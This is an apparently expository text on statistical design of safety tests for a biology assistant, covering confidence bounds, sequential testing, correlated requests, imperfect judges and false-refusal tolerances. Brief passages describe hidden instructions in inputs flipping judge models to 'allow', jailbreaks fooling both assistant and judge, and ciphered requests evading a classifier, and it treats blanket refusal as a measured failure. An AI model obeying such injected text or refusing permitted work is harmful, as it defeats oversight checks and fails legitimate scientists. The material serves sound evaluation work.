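If the developer is willing to continue to 628 requests and then to 773, the total chance of passing an assistant whose true rate is 1% reaches 10.7%, and the same reasoning would justify continuing further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a false positive eventually. Likewise, a developer who recalculates the ordinary bound after every request, and stops when it falls below 1%, will eventually pass an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1%.

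Stopping the test early is harmless once the assistant has failed. In the 628-request design, the assistant fails at the third unsafe pass, and testers can save the remaining requests for later.

The developer can also extend the test, provided the extension is planned in advance and the extra chance of passing it creates is accounted for. For example, the developer could start with 368 requests and pass the assistant if there are no unsafe passes. If there is exactly one, the developer runs another 129 requests and passes the assistant if there are no more. An assistant with a true unsafe-pass rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing under this plan. At a true rate of 0.2%, the assistant passes 75% of the time, about as often as with 473 requests and one allowed failure, but the test uses only about 414 requests on average.

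### Trying again with new requests

A second way to get a pass is to run a new test after a failed one. As with the ten versions in the earlier example, an assistant whose unsafe-pass rate is exactly 1% would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts, each with 299 new requests. Using new requests does not prevent this, because the error comes from ignoring the failed attempts.

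The developer can avoid this by dividing the 5% among the attempts before making the first one. For example, each attempt can get half the share of the one before, starting with 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second. The shares then never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. With no failures allowed, the first attempt requires 368 requests, the second 437, the third 505, and each further attempt only about 69 more than the last.

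This also works when the developer repairs the assistant between attempts. The guarantee then covers the whole series, so the chance that a version with a rate above 1% ever passes is at most 5%. A repaired assistant is arguably a different system that should get a full 5% of its own, and this argument has some force for a single repair made for good reasons. But a developer could repeat the argument after every trivial change, and a regulator can't easily distinguish the two cases. At the least, a test report should list the failed attempts.

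### Tests that permit looking at any time

A developer who wants to look at the results after every request can use a **sequential test**, which is designed for that. The oldest is Abraham Wald's from 1945, and Zhou and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the assistant's rate is 1%, on the assumption that it is really 0.2%:

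1. After each safe outcome, the developer multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%.
2. After each unsafe pass, the developer multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, which leaves a fifth.
3. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2, which is 1. The bets are fair, and if the rate is above 1% they lose money on average.
4. Someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the person looks and whenever they stop.
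5. The developer therefore passes the assistant as soon as the money reaches 20.

A running total of this kind is called an e-process. It reaches 20 after 373 requests with no unsafe passes, 574 with one, 775 with two, and 976 with three. The fixed designs need 299, 473, 628 and 773 requests for the same numbers of unsafe passes. The e-process needs more because it lets the developer stop at any point.

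An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% eventually passes this test, after about 620 requests on average, whereas it fails the fixed test of 628 requests 13% of the time. Some runs are much longer than the average, so the developer needs a large reserve of requests. The developer can also choose to give up once the money falls below a tenth of the starting amount. With this rule, it abandons an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% at most 10% of the time.

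No scheme of this kind can pass the assistant after fewer than 299 clean requests, because an assistant with an unsafe-pass rate of exactly 1% would get through any shorter run cleanly more than 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report firm conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some experiments, but those concern much larger shortfalls in performance. Their auditors also choose each case based on earlier results, to find weak spots. Zhou and colleagues note that results gathered this way can't be used to test a system's average performance, and the assistant's limit applies to an average over the declared mix. The sequential test must still draw each new request at random from that mix.

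An **always-valid bound** is an upper confidence bound that holds whenever the developer stops testing. The developer runs a separate series of bets against every possible rate, and the bound is the highest rate whose series has not yet reached 20. *CELEUS* builds its intervals this way and chooses informative questions, so it needs 54% to 62% fewer questions than a standard version of the method. But its target interval is 5 percentage points wide. It also adds a margin for the difference between its pool of questions and the wider population. For a pool of 68,221 questions, that margin is about 0.57 points even if someone grades the entire pool, which would be more than half of a 1% limit.

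The choice of formula matters even more here than it did for a fixed sample. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling once the observed rate plus a margin falls below the limit. Its Hoeffding-type margin is meant to hold at all sample sizes at once. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this rule would need about 32,300 clean requests to stop, nearly 90 times as many as the betting method.

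### Why a repair uses up the test requests

Suppose the assistant's true unsafe-pass rate is 2% and a test of 299 requests produces six unsafe passes. The developer adds rules that block those six requests and close variants, then runs the same 299 requests again. This time there are no unsafe passes, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.997%. But if the six requests represented a wide range of attacks that the new rules don't cover, the true rate may still be close to 2%.

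The formula fails after the repair because it assumes the requests were drawn at random, independently of the assistant, and the developer has now shaped the assistant around them. Training the model on the failed requests has the same effect, as does just reading them before rewriting the safety instructions.

Whether the old requests can be reused depends on whether the results influenced the change. Mandap and colleagues apply the same rule to their document checks. Someone may recalculate on the old data if they chose the new procedure without using those data, but needs fresh data if they tuned it on them. If the biology assistant's developer had scheduled a model update before the test and made it without looking at the results, it could run the old requests on the new version, though in practice it would have to prove that nobody had looked.

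The one exception is a change simple enough to analyze mathematically. Suppose a single classifier does all the blocking, giving each request a danger score and blocking those above a threshold. After scoring 299 random hazardous requests, the developer lowers the threshold until it blocks all of them. More than 1% of hazardous requests would still get through only if the sample had missed the lowest-scoring 1%, which happens with probability 0.99^299, or about 5%. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their age threshold this way and caution that the reliability estimate could be too optimistic. The guarantee still holds when only a single threshold is adjusted, but it would fail if the developer also retrained the classifier on the sample.

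The method can fail to clear many legitimate users, because one unusual test item sets the threshold. In a simulation by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, a sample of 600 under-age customers included one whom the software estimated to be almost 27, and the threshold that caught all 600 cleared only 71% of adults. Another sample, of 1,500, had no such outlier, and its threshold cleared 77%.

For anything more complicated than a threshold, the developer needs new requests, and having them ready is easier than commissioning them after a failure. The biology assistant's developer has its experts write a pool several times larger than the first test requires, keeps it from the engineers, and draws from it without replacement. Requests from earlier attempts can still be used to check that old faults have not returned, but they no longer count towards the 628.

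## Dependent trials and grading errors

The biology assistant's 628 requests can support a 1% limit only if each request is an independent trial and the judge recognises every unsafe pass. In practice, experts writing hundreds of dangerous requests reuse ideas, and a judge reading hundreds of replies misses some harmful ones. Both problems make a clean result easier to get, so the calculated bound can be lower than the evidence justifies.

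### Ten versions of one request

Suppose the experts write 30 hazardous requests and reword each one nine times, making 300 requests in 30 families of ten. If there are no unsafe passes, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.99%. But an assistant that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the other nine for the same reason, so nine rewordings provide less information than nine unrelated requests would.

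The within-group correlation measures how closely outcomes in the same family agree. It is 0 if one outcome does not help predict another, and 1 if all ten are always the same. If the true rate is 1%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that once one request in a family has produced an unsafe pass, each of the others has an 11% chance of doing so instead of 1%.

The **design effect** is the factor by which this similarity shrinks the sample's information. For families of m requests with a within-group correlation of ρ,

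design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect for the 300 requests is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so they give about as much information as 158 independent requests (300/1.9). With no unsafe passes, the upper bound is 1.9%, nearly twice the limit.

Adding more rewordings to each family provides little extra information. With 20 versions in each of the 30 families, the test would be equivalent to 207 independent requests, while the same 600 requests spread over 60 families of ten would be equivalent to 316. At this correlation, 30 families can never be equivalent to more than 300 independent requests, however many versions each contains.

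The figure of 1.9% is an approximation because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and the chance of a clean test depends on more than the variance. A **beta-binomial model** calculates that chance directly:

1. Each family has its own unsafe-pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The mean, a/(a + b), is the assistant's true rate.
2. The correlation determines how much families differ, because ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9.
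3. Given its family's rate, each request is an independent trial. A family of ten is clean with probability b/9 × (b + 1)/10 × … × (b + 9)/18.
4. At a true rate of 1%, this is 93.2%, compared with 90.4% for ten unrelated requests. All 30 families are clean 12% of the time instead of 5%.
5. The chance of a clean test falls to 5% at a true rate of 1.4%, which is the upper bound.

Other patterns with the same correlation give different bounds. If the requests in one family in ten always shared an outcome, and the requests in the other families were independent, the bound would be only 1.1%. The design effect gives 1.9%, which is close to the highest bound any pattern with this correlation can produce after a clean test, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who does not know the pattern.

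The developer is unlikely to know the correlation either. A clean test cannot be used to estimate it, because there are no failures to compare. An earlier version that failed more often might provide an estimate, if its failures clustered in the same way. Without such data, the developer can count each family as a single trial. If thirty families are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 9.5% of families would produce any unsafe pass in ten versions. The rate per request cannot exceed the rate per family, so the same bound applies to it whatever the correlation.

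If the developer draws 300 requests at random from a fixed pool, the ordinary bound is valid for that pool no matter how similar its requests are. But if the experts built the pool from 30 ideas, the bound provides little information about attackers with other ideas. A claim about the whole threat model therefore rests on a sample of 30 ideas rather than 300 requests.

Trials can also depend on one another even when the requests have nothing in common. The biology assistant suspends an account after five blocked requests, and some developers apply stricter rules to accounts that look risky. If testers sent every request from one account, the early refusals could cause the later ones. Testers can avoid this by sending each request from a new account, unless the test is meant to measure how the assistant treats a persistent user.

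### BioFirewall's 288 plans

The genome-design screen *BioFirewall* refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-refusal rate. This bound holds only if the plans are independent. The same calculation applies to unsafe passes.

The developers generated all 288 plans from three templates. One template produced 280 plans for disabling a single gene, which differ only in the gene's name. Another produced seven plans for deleting a long stretch of DNA, which differ only in its length. The third produced one plan for a mouse model of a disease. If the three templates are the independent units, the result is zero refusals in three trials, and the upper bound is 63.2%.

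The developers report both figures and claim no guarantee for deployment. They also point out that the screen is deterministic, so it always gives the same plan the same verdict. Its refusal rate on these 288 plans is therefore exactly zero. Its refusal rate on other plans that legitimate researchers might submit is uncertain, and the 288 are not a sample of those.

A figure of 63.2% may give too little weight to the 280 gene plans. The screen looks up each gene's role in cancer and other hazards, so changing the gene could change the verdict. The 280 acceptances are therefore evidence about how the screen treats plans of that type, though they provide almost none about other types. Outside the test set, the developers found and corrected two ways a plan's phrasing could cause a false refusal. The 288 plans could not have revealed either fault because their phrasing was fixed.

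The biology assistant's developer could make the same mistake by inserting 96 pathogen names into each of three request templates. A clean result would show that the assistant recognises those three templates whichever pathogen they mention, but it would not bring the upper bound on the whole stratum's unsafe-pass rate close to 1%.

### Prompts, repeated responses and campaigns

Before counting trials, the developer has to decide what one trial is. It could be a prompt, one of several responses to the same prompt, or a whole campaign in which an attacker adapts each attempt to the last reply.

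Anthropic's 2023 disclosure for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, shows how much this choice matters. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* gave both figures but not that each prompt had five responses, a detail Kaur takes from the model card.

Suppose a prompt counted as a failure if any of its five responses was harmful. Four failures in 328 prompts give an upper bound of 2.8% on the share of prompts that fail. The number of harmful responses among the 1,640 could be anything from four to 20. If a reader treated all the responses as independent, the bound on the rate per response would be 0.56% with four harmful responses, which is below a 1% limit, and 1.8% with 20. The card does not give this number, so the only bound a reader can defend is 2.8%. That bound also covers the rate per response, which cannot exceed the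 rate per prompt.

Repeated responses help find failures that a single response would miss. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four language models on the same 90 prompts, collecting first three responses per prompt and then 100. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero both times, yet responses to the same prompt varied. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 responses than with three.

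For estimating a rate over all prompts, 100 responses to each of 90 prompts provide far less information than 9,000 independent trials. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the design effect would be 50.5, and the 9,000 responses would be equivalent to about 178 independent trials. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that assuming it can understate the uncertainty, since responses may share model or server state. For comparisons across temperatures, he calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, each with all its responses, instead of single responses.

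Resampling fails when a test finds no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval has zero width. *BioFirewall* gives this reason for using exact binomial intervals for subgroups with no errors.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt is appropriate when the question is about particular prompts, such as those on a regulator's fixed list or one that an attacker keeps resending. For the biology assistant, the limit applies to a whole mix of requests, so the developer learns more from sending 628 different requests once each than from sending 63 requests ten times each.

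For a campaign, the number of probes can be even more misleading. If ten experts each send 100 probes, adapting as they go, and none succeeds, the result is zero successes in ten campaigns. The upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 26%. Treating the 1,000 probes as independent would instead give an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that a single probe succeeds. For the same reason, the total number of queries in a red-team programme, such as the 695,000 in Anthropic's, is not a sample size.

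A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that is as much evidence that the system is acceptable as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

### Unsafe passes that the judge misses

Even with independent trials, a test with no flags means only that the judge found no unsafe passes. If the true unsafe-pass rate is p and the judge catches a share s of unsafe passes, the rate of caught unsafe passes is s × p. The test puts an upper bound on s × p, so the upper bound on p is roughly the nominal bound divided by s.

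If the grader catches 80% of unsafe passes (s = 0.8), zero flags in 299 trials give an upper bound of 1.25% instead of 0.997%. To support the 1% limit, the developer has to show that the rate of caught unsafe passes is below 0.8%, which takes 373 trials with no flags.

A catch rate of 80% is realistic for a language model used as a judge. Hu's *Safety-Flag* combined seven public safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, and asked models which items to flag. The table shows how using each of four of these models as the judge would affect the assistant's test if their error rates stayed the same.

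| Judge | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Trials needed for the 1% limit | Safe replies flagged in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 323 | 88 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% | 371 | 36 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 24.9% | 5.7% | 398 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 652 | 64 |

The trial counts assume that experts review every flag and find only false alarms. Gemma-2-9B needs the fewest trials because it misses the least, but it also creates the most work for reviewers. These are small models, and most items concern offensive or generally harmful content, so a stronger model with a good biology rubric might do better.

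Specialised biology can also make judging harder. *BioFirewall* tested five language models on classifying 200 protein sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Three models recognised between 1% and 5% of the toxin stand-ins. At s = 0.05, a test of 299 replies with none flagged as unsafe would give an upper bound of 20%. Raw sequences are harder to judge than prose, but a harmful answer from a biology assistant might well contain one.

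One of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a verdict on only 29 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. It flagged 11 of those 29, a catch rate of 38%. If refusals also count as flags, the catch rate is 82% of all 100 stand-ins, but the model then flags 18% of the harmless sequences. The developer has to decide before the test how to count a judge's refusals.

An attack on the assistant may also affect the judge. In *BioFirewall*'s tests, instructions hidden in the input changed the verdicts of two open models from blocking to allowing, in eight of 12 trials for each model. If the text that the judge reads still contains a jailbreak, the jailbreak could cause the assistant to give an unsafe answer and the judge to grade that answer as safe.

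A judge can also apply the wrong rule consistently. Broadwater counted failures under three definitions. GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate was 1.3% counting only harmful responses, 1.7% after adding other failures to refuse, and 7.8% after also adding incoherent text. Gemma 3N's rate was 2.5 to 11 times as high as GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition. For the biology assistant, incoherent text is not an unsafe pass, so a judge that flagged it would raise a false alarm.

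### How to estimate the catch rate

The developer can estimate s by giving the judge replies that experts have already found to be harmful. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100. The true catch rate could be lower than 80%, so the developer needs a lower confidence bound on it as well as an upper bound on the rate of flags. The usual method splits the 5% allowance for error between them:

1. At 97.5% confidence, 80 catches in 100 give a lower bound of 70.8% on the catch rate.
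2. The rate of caught unsafe passes therefore has to be below 0.708%. Showing this at 97.5% confidence takes 520 clean trials.
3. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time.

An uneven split can require fewer requests. If the developer allows 1% for the catch rate and 4% for the flags, the lower bound on the catch rate falls to 69%, but the test needs only about 465 requests. As with several strata, the developer has to fix the shares before seeing the results.

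Finding suitable labelled cases is harder than the arithmetic. A good safeguard rarely fails, so the developer will have few real unsafe passes on which to test the judge. Removing the safeguards produces plenty of harmful replies, but these may be blatant, whereas replies that get past a safeguard may hedge or leave out the obvious words. If the judge resembles the classifier that blocks replies, both may miss the same kinds of reply. The judge could then catch 95% of the labelled cases but almost none of the real unsafe passes.

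The labelled cases must also be independent. A hundred harmful replies to five prompts would mostly show how the judge handles those five topics.

### False alarms

When a judge flags safe replies, the assistant looks more dangerous than it is. If a judge flags 1% of safe replies, a flawless assistant's expected measured rate is exactly at the limit, and it would pass the 628-request test only 5% of the time.

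Experts can review every flag and clear the false alarms, which takes little work for a test of this size. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would read about 13 of the 628 replies. The developer can then choose a judge that flags too many replies rather than too few, because a missed unsafe pass is worse than an extra review. Experts can also clear a harmful reply by mistake, so the labelled cases have to go through their review too.

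It is riskier to send experts only the replies that the judge is unsure about. The models Hu tested stated 94% confidence on average, but only 74% of their decisions were right. When people reviewed the least confident half, the error rate on the rest was 15%, compared with 26% overall. That is useful for everyday moderation, but 15% is far too high for a 1% limit.

### How human labels correct a model judge

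If nobody reviews the flags, a formula can correct for both kinds of error. With a false-alarm rate of f, the expected share of flagged replies is f + (s − f) × p. Solving for p gives

estimated true rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe passes, flags 2% of safe replies (the false-alarm rate, f), and flags 2.5% of all replies in the test. The estimated unsafe-pass rate is 0.64%. If f is really 1.5%, the estimate rises to 1.27%, so an error of half a percentage point in f is enough to move the estimate from below the limit to above it.

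Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relation into a test. Experts label a small set of replies to estimate s and f, and the judge labels a much larger set. The test converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the flag rate, which it then lowers to allow for uncertainty from sampling replies and from estimating s and f. The system passes if its flag rate is below the lowered limit.

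Feng and colleagues show when this test is more likely to pass a good system than a test based on the expert labels alone. The advantage depends on the quality of the judge. They also find that every practical method does worse than a test in which s and f are known exactly, because estimating them adds uncertainty.

Their main illustration uses a failure-rate limit of 25%, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 from the judge. At that failure rate, 100 replies contain about 25 harmful ones for estimating s, the judge's catch rate. At 1%, they contain about one, so the developer would have to add harmful replies from elsewhere. The method also relies on a normal approximation. If the sample has only a few harmful replies and the judge catches them all, the formula assigns no uncertainty to the catch rate.

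False alarms are the larger obstacle at a 1% limit. If the judge flags 80% of unsafe replies (s = 0.8) and 2% of safe ones (f = 2%), it would flag 2.78% of replies from an assistant at the limit and 2.16% from one with the hoped-for rate of 0.2%. To distinguish the two, the developer has to know f very precisely. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the developer would need more than 1,300 expert-labelled safe replies to give the better assistant even a 50% chance of passing, however many replies the judge labelled. If experts instead read all 628 replies and make no mistakes, the same assistant passes 87% of the time.

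**Prediction-powered inference** corrects for the judge's errors without estimating s and f separately. In its basic form, the developer averages the judge's labels over all replies, has experts label a random subset, and adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's on that subset. Feng and colleagues found that versions of this method were more likely than theirs to pass a good system. They prefer their own because it shows which errors the judge makes, which helps in choosing a better judge.

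*Stratified data*, a worked example from the statistics library glide, simulates a chatbot that serves three regions and makes things up in 8.4% of conversations. A judge that labels 4,400 conversations puts the rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 3.3% to 4.5%, which excludes the true rate. Human labels on 400 conversations give 7.0%, with an interval from 4.5% to 9.5%. Correcting the judge separately in each region also gives 7.0%, but narrows the interval to between 5.0% and 9.0%. This is about as precise as an estimate from 603 human labels alone.

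The example then tests whether the rate is above a tolerance of 5%, assuming that it is not unless the data show otherwise. Under that assumption, the human labels alone would not be enough to conclude that the chatbot exceeds the tolerance, even though the rate estimated from them is 7.0%. A test of a safety limit needs to assume instead, as Feng and colleagues do, that the system fails unless the data show that it is within the limit.

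The correction also breaks down when failures are very rare. Suppose a judge labels 5,000 of the biology assistant's replies and experts check 400 of them, and neither finds anything harmful. The corrected estimate and its standard error are then both zero, which wrongly implies certainty, as the normal approximation does after any test with no failures. The exact bound from the experts' 400 labels is 0.75%, and it makes no use of the judge's 5,000 labels. Those labels can improve the bound only if the developer has separate evidence about how many unsafe passes the judge misses.

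### The assistant's test after both corrections

The biology assistant's developer has experts grade every reply, which is affordable for a limit of 1%. It also draws each request from a different family, so it doesn't have to guess the correlation between requests in the same family, but it needs a pool with hundreds of families.

Experts also miss harmful replies, so to check them, the developer mixes 200 replies already known to be harmful in with the real ones, without telling the graders which they are. It declares before the test that passing requires the graders to miss at most six of the 200 known cases and to find at most two unsafe passes among the real replies.

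If the graders catch less than 94.2% of unsafe passes, they meet the first condition at most 5% of the time. If they catch at least that share, an assistant at the 1% limit meets the second condition at most 5% of the time, provided the test has 667 requests. Passing requires both conditions, so the chance of passing an unsafe assistant is at most 5% in either case. The developer doesn't have to split the 5% allowance between the two conditions, because it fixed the required catch rate in advance instead of calculating a bound from the graders' results.

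The two corrections therefore add 39 requests to the original 628. If the assistant's true rate is 0.2% and the graders catch 99% of unsafe passes, the assistant passes the test about 85% of the time, above the developer's target of 80%. The 200 known cases must be as hard to recognise as real unsafe passes, so the developer includes replies that hedge, omit steps or bury the harmful part in a long answer.

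## How a tolerance for false refusals constrains the test

An assistant that refused every request would pass the test, because it would have no unsafe passes among the 667 hazardous requests or in any larger sample, but it would be useless to scientists. A system that blocked 99.5% of requests at random would have an unsafe-pass rate of 0.5%, half the limit, but its false-refusal rate would be 99.5%.

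A safeguard can therefore meet a limit on unsafe passes without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The biology assistant's developer also declared a false-refusal tolerance of 0.5%, which is harder to meet if the safeguard refuses more requests to reduce unsafe passes.

### The joint rule

Under the **joint rule**, the assistant passes only if two upper confidence bounds, both at 95%, are low enough:

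- the bound on its unsafe-pass rate in the highest-risk stratum is at most 1%;
- the bound on its false-refusal rate among harmless requests is at most 0.5%.

Both results have to come from the same configuration. The trial run would have met neither requirement. Its 2 unsafe passes in 400 requests gave an upper bound of 1.57%, and its 8 false refusals in 2,000 gave one of 0.72%.

Each part of the test can use the full 5% allowance for error, for the same reason that several strata needed no correction when every one had to pass. If an assistant's true rate is above the declared value for either part, it passes that part at most 5% of the time, so it passes both at most 5% of the time.

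The 5% applies to the verdict that both rates are within their declared values. If the developer also publishes the two bounds and wants 95% confidence that both are right, each bound needs 97.5% confidence, as with separate bounds for several strata.

An assistant that deserves to pass is less likely to do so under the joint rule. If it has an 85% chance of passing the hazardous part and an 81% chance of passing the harmless part, and the two samples are independent, it passes both 69% of the time. Without independence, the chance is still at least 66%, because the chance of failing at least one part is at most 15% plus 19%, or 34%.

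### How many harmless requests the test needs

The calculation is the same as for hazardous requests, with a different ceiling. If the developer allows no refusals, 598 harmless requests are enough to show a false-refusal rate of at most 0.5%. But few useful systems would pass that test, so the developer allows some refusals and enlarges the sample.

| True false-refusal rate | 598 requests, none allowed | 2,100 requests, 5 allowed | 3,900 requests, 12 allowed | 5,100 requests, 17 allowed |
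|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 57% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.4% | 9% | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The developer hopes for a true false-refusal rate of 0.25%, half the tolerance, and chooses 3,900 requests with 12 refusals allowed. This sample is almost six times the size of the hazardous one, partly because the tolerance for false refusals is half the limit on unsafe passes. The developer also expects a false-refusal rate of half the tolerance but an unsafe-pass rate of only a fifth of the limit, and a smaller gap takes more requests to detect.

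The trial run's observed rate was 0.4%, which gives little reason to expect a true rate of 0.25%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.4% would pass the test only 22% of the time.

Combining the two samples gives the following designs. The chances assume the hoped-for rates of 0.2% and 0.25%, and graders who catch 99% of unsafe passes.

| Hazardous requests | Harmless requests | Chance of passing the hazardous part | Chance of passing the harmless part | Chance of passing both |
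|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667, two failures allowed | 3,900, 12 refusals allowed | 85% | 81% | 69% |
| 821, three failures allowed | 5,100, 17 refusals allowed | 92% | 90% | 83% |

The developer set its 80% target for each part separately, so it uses the first design, which has 4,567 requests in total. A developer who wanted an 80% chance of passing the whole test could use the second design, which has 5,921.

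Harmless requests are easier to collect than hazardous ones, but their labels matter just as much. If 13 of the 3,900 were really hazardous, a flawless assistant would block them and fail the test. Experts therefore have to check the labels before the test, because if they checked only the refused requests afterwards, they might be tempted to judge every refusal justified.

### Setting the threshold on harmless requests

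A developer can often control the false-refusal rate directly, by choosing the danger score above which a classifier blocks an exchange. Lowering this threshold reduces unsafe passes and increases false refusals. Statisticians call a classifier that keeps one error below a ceiling, and then makes the other as small as possible, a **Neyman–Pearson classifier**. Applied to the assistant, the method is:

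1. Draw 598 harmless requests at random from the declared population and record their scores without blocking any.
2. Set the threshold at the highest score in the sample.
3. More than 0.5% of harmless requests can score above that threshold only if the sample missed the highest-scoring 0.5% entirely. The probability of that is 0.995^598, or just under 5%.
4. Freeze the threshold, along with the model, its instructions and every other safeguard.
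5. Draw fresh hazardous requests, run them through the frozen system and count the unsafe passes.

The hazardous requests have to be new to everyone who worked on the classifier. If the developer tried several thresholds on them and kept the best, the test would have the same fault as a test repeated after a repair. Earlier, a developer used 299 hazardous requests to set a threshold that met the unsafe-pass limit, whereas this method sets the threshold to meet the false-refusal tolerance. With only one threshold to adjust, the developer can guarantee one of the declared values in this way but must test whether the other holds.

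With a larger sample, the threshold can be lower than the highest score. For 3,885 harmless requests, it is the 13th highest score, which leaves 12 above it, the most false refusals the test allows. If the model declines a harmless request, the developer gives that request an infinitely high score, so refusals from every part of the system count toward the same limit. If the model alone declines more than 12 of the 3,885, the assistant fails the test at any classifier threshold.

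The method works because the false-refusal rate can only fall as the threshold rises. Other error rates may both rise and fall, so the order of the search matters. Uddin and colleagues choose a threshold for sending inputs to a simpler model, and want few bad results among the inputs they send. Their procedure starts at the loosest threshold and tries stricter ones until the exact bound is low enough, without correcting for the number tried. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first threshold that fails. Their procedure continues after failures until a threshold passes, so each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck.

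Calibration can't simply replace the harmless part of the joint test, either. The threshold has up to a 5% chance of coming out too low, which makes the assistant refuse too much. When that happens, the assistant also blocks more hazardous requests and so passes the hazardous part more easily. Otherwise, the hazardous part still has its own 5% chance of passing an unsafe assistant. The total chance of a wrong pass can therefore reach 9.75%.

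The developer could give each step 2.5%, or test the frozen system on new harmless requests. The biology assistant's developer uses new requests. It calibrates the threshold to refuse about 0.25% of harmless requests rather than 0.5%, because an assistant that only just met the tolerance would probably fail the test of 3,900 requests.

### How far apart the scores have to be

A threshold can satisfy both requirements only if the scores separate hazardous requests from harmless ones well enough. In a simple model, each group's scores follow a normal distribution, with the same spread but different averages.

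A false-refusal tolerance of 0.5% requires a threshold 2.58 standard deviations above the harmless average. If the hazardous average is four standard deviations above the harmless one, that threshold is 1.42 standard deviations below the hazardous average, and 7.7% of hazardous requests get through. For only 1% to get through, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations below the hazardous average, so the two averages must be 2.58 + 2.33, or about 4.9, standard deviations apart.

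| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Unsafe passes if 0.5% of harmless requests are refused | False refusals if 1% of hazardous requests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 34% | 25% |
| 4.0 | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 4.9 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5.7 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

At a distance of 4.9, the assistant's rates would exactly equal both declared values, and it would almost never pass the test. It needs a distance of about 5.7 to reach the hoped-for rates of 0.2% and 0.25%.

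A small calibration sample makes the trade-off worse. Setting the threshold at the highest of 598 harmless scores gives an average false-refusal rate of 0.17%, a third of the tolerance. At a distance of four, that threshold would let through about 14% of hazardous requests instead of 7.7%. With 20,000 harmless requests, the developer could set the threshold at the 84th highest score and refuse 0.42% on average, which would reduce unsafe passes to 8.6%. Collecting thousands more harmless requests can make the assistant safer without changing the classifier.

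Getting from 7.7% to 1% requires better separation, and a second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each separate the groups by four standard deviations. If their errors were independent, the average of their scores would separate the groups by 5.7. If the errors had a correlation above about 0.33, the separation would fall short of the 4.9 needed. For Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier with a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity and takes very little compute. The two scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone.

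The normal model is only an illustration, because both declared values concern the extreme tails, where real scores are least likely to follow a normal curve. Jailbreaks are one reason. Suppose 2% of hazardous requests used a cipher that made them score like harmless ones. A threshold that refused 0.5% of harmless requests would let nearly all of these disguised requests through, so the unsafe-pass rate would be about 2% even if the classifier caught all other hazardous requests. The test on fresh hazardous requests does not depend on the shape of the curves, but it can detect this weakness only if the declared mix includes such ciphers.

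### Per request, per user or per profession

A tolerance of 0.5% can mean three different things.

The per-request false-refusal rate is the share of all harmless requests that the assistant refuses. The test of 3,900 requests measures this rate, as long as the requests do not come from just a few people who ask similar questions.

Measured per user, the false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate users who are refused at least once over some period. Suppose each user sends 200 harmless requests and the assistant refuses each one with an independent probability of 0.5%, the declared tolerance. The chance that a user is never refused is 0.995^200, or 37%, so 63% of users are refused at least once. To keep that share below 10%, the per-request rate would have to be about 0.05%, a tenth of the tolerance.

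But refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. At the same per-request rate, the assistant could refuse everything from one user in 200 and nothing from anyone else, or refuse every user exactly once. Distinguishing these cases requires a sample of users with the full history of each user's requests. For a scientist who runs the assistant inside an automated process, the relevant unit is the whole process. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of being refused, a process with 50 requests has a 22% chance of at least one refusal.

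The false-refusal rate within a profession is the share of that group's requests that the assistant refuses. If biologists send 1% of a general chatbot's traffic and the chatbot refuses 5% of their requests, those refusals amount to 0.05% of all traffic. A company could truthfully report the 0.05% figure while its chatbot refused one in twenty requests from biologists.

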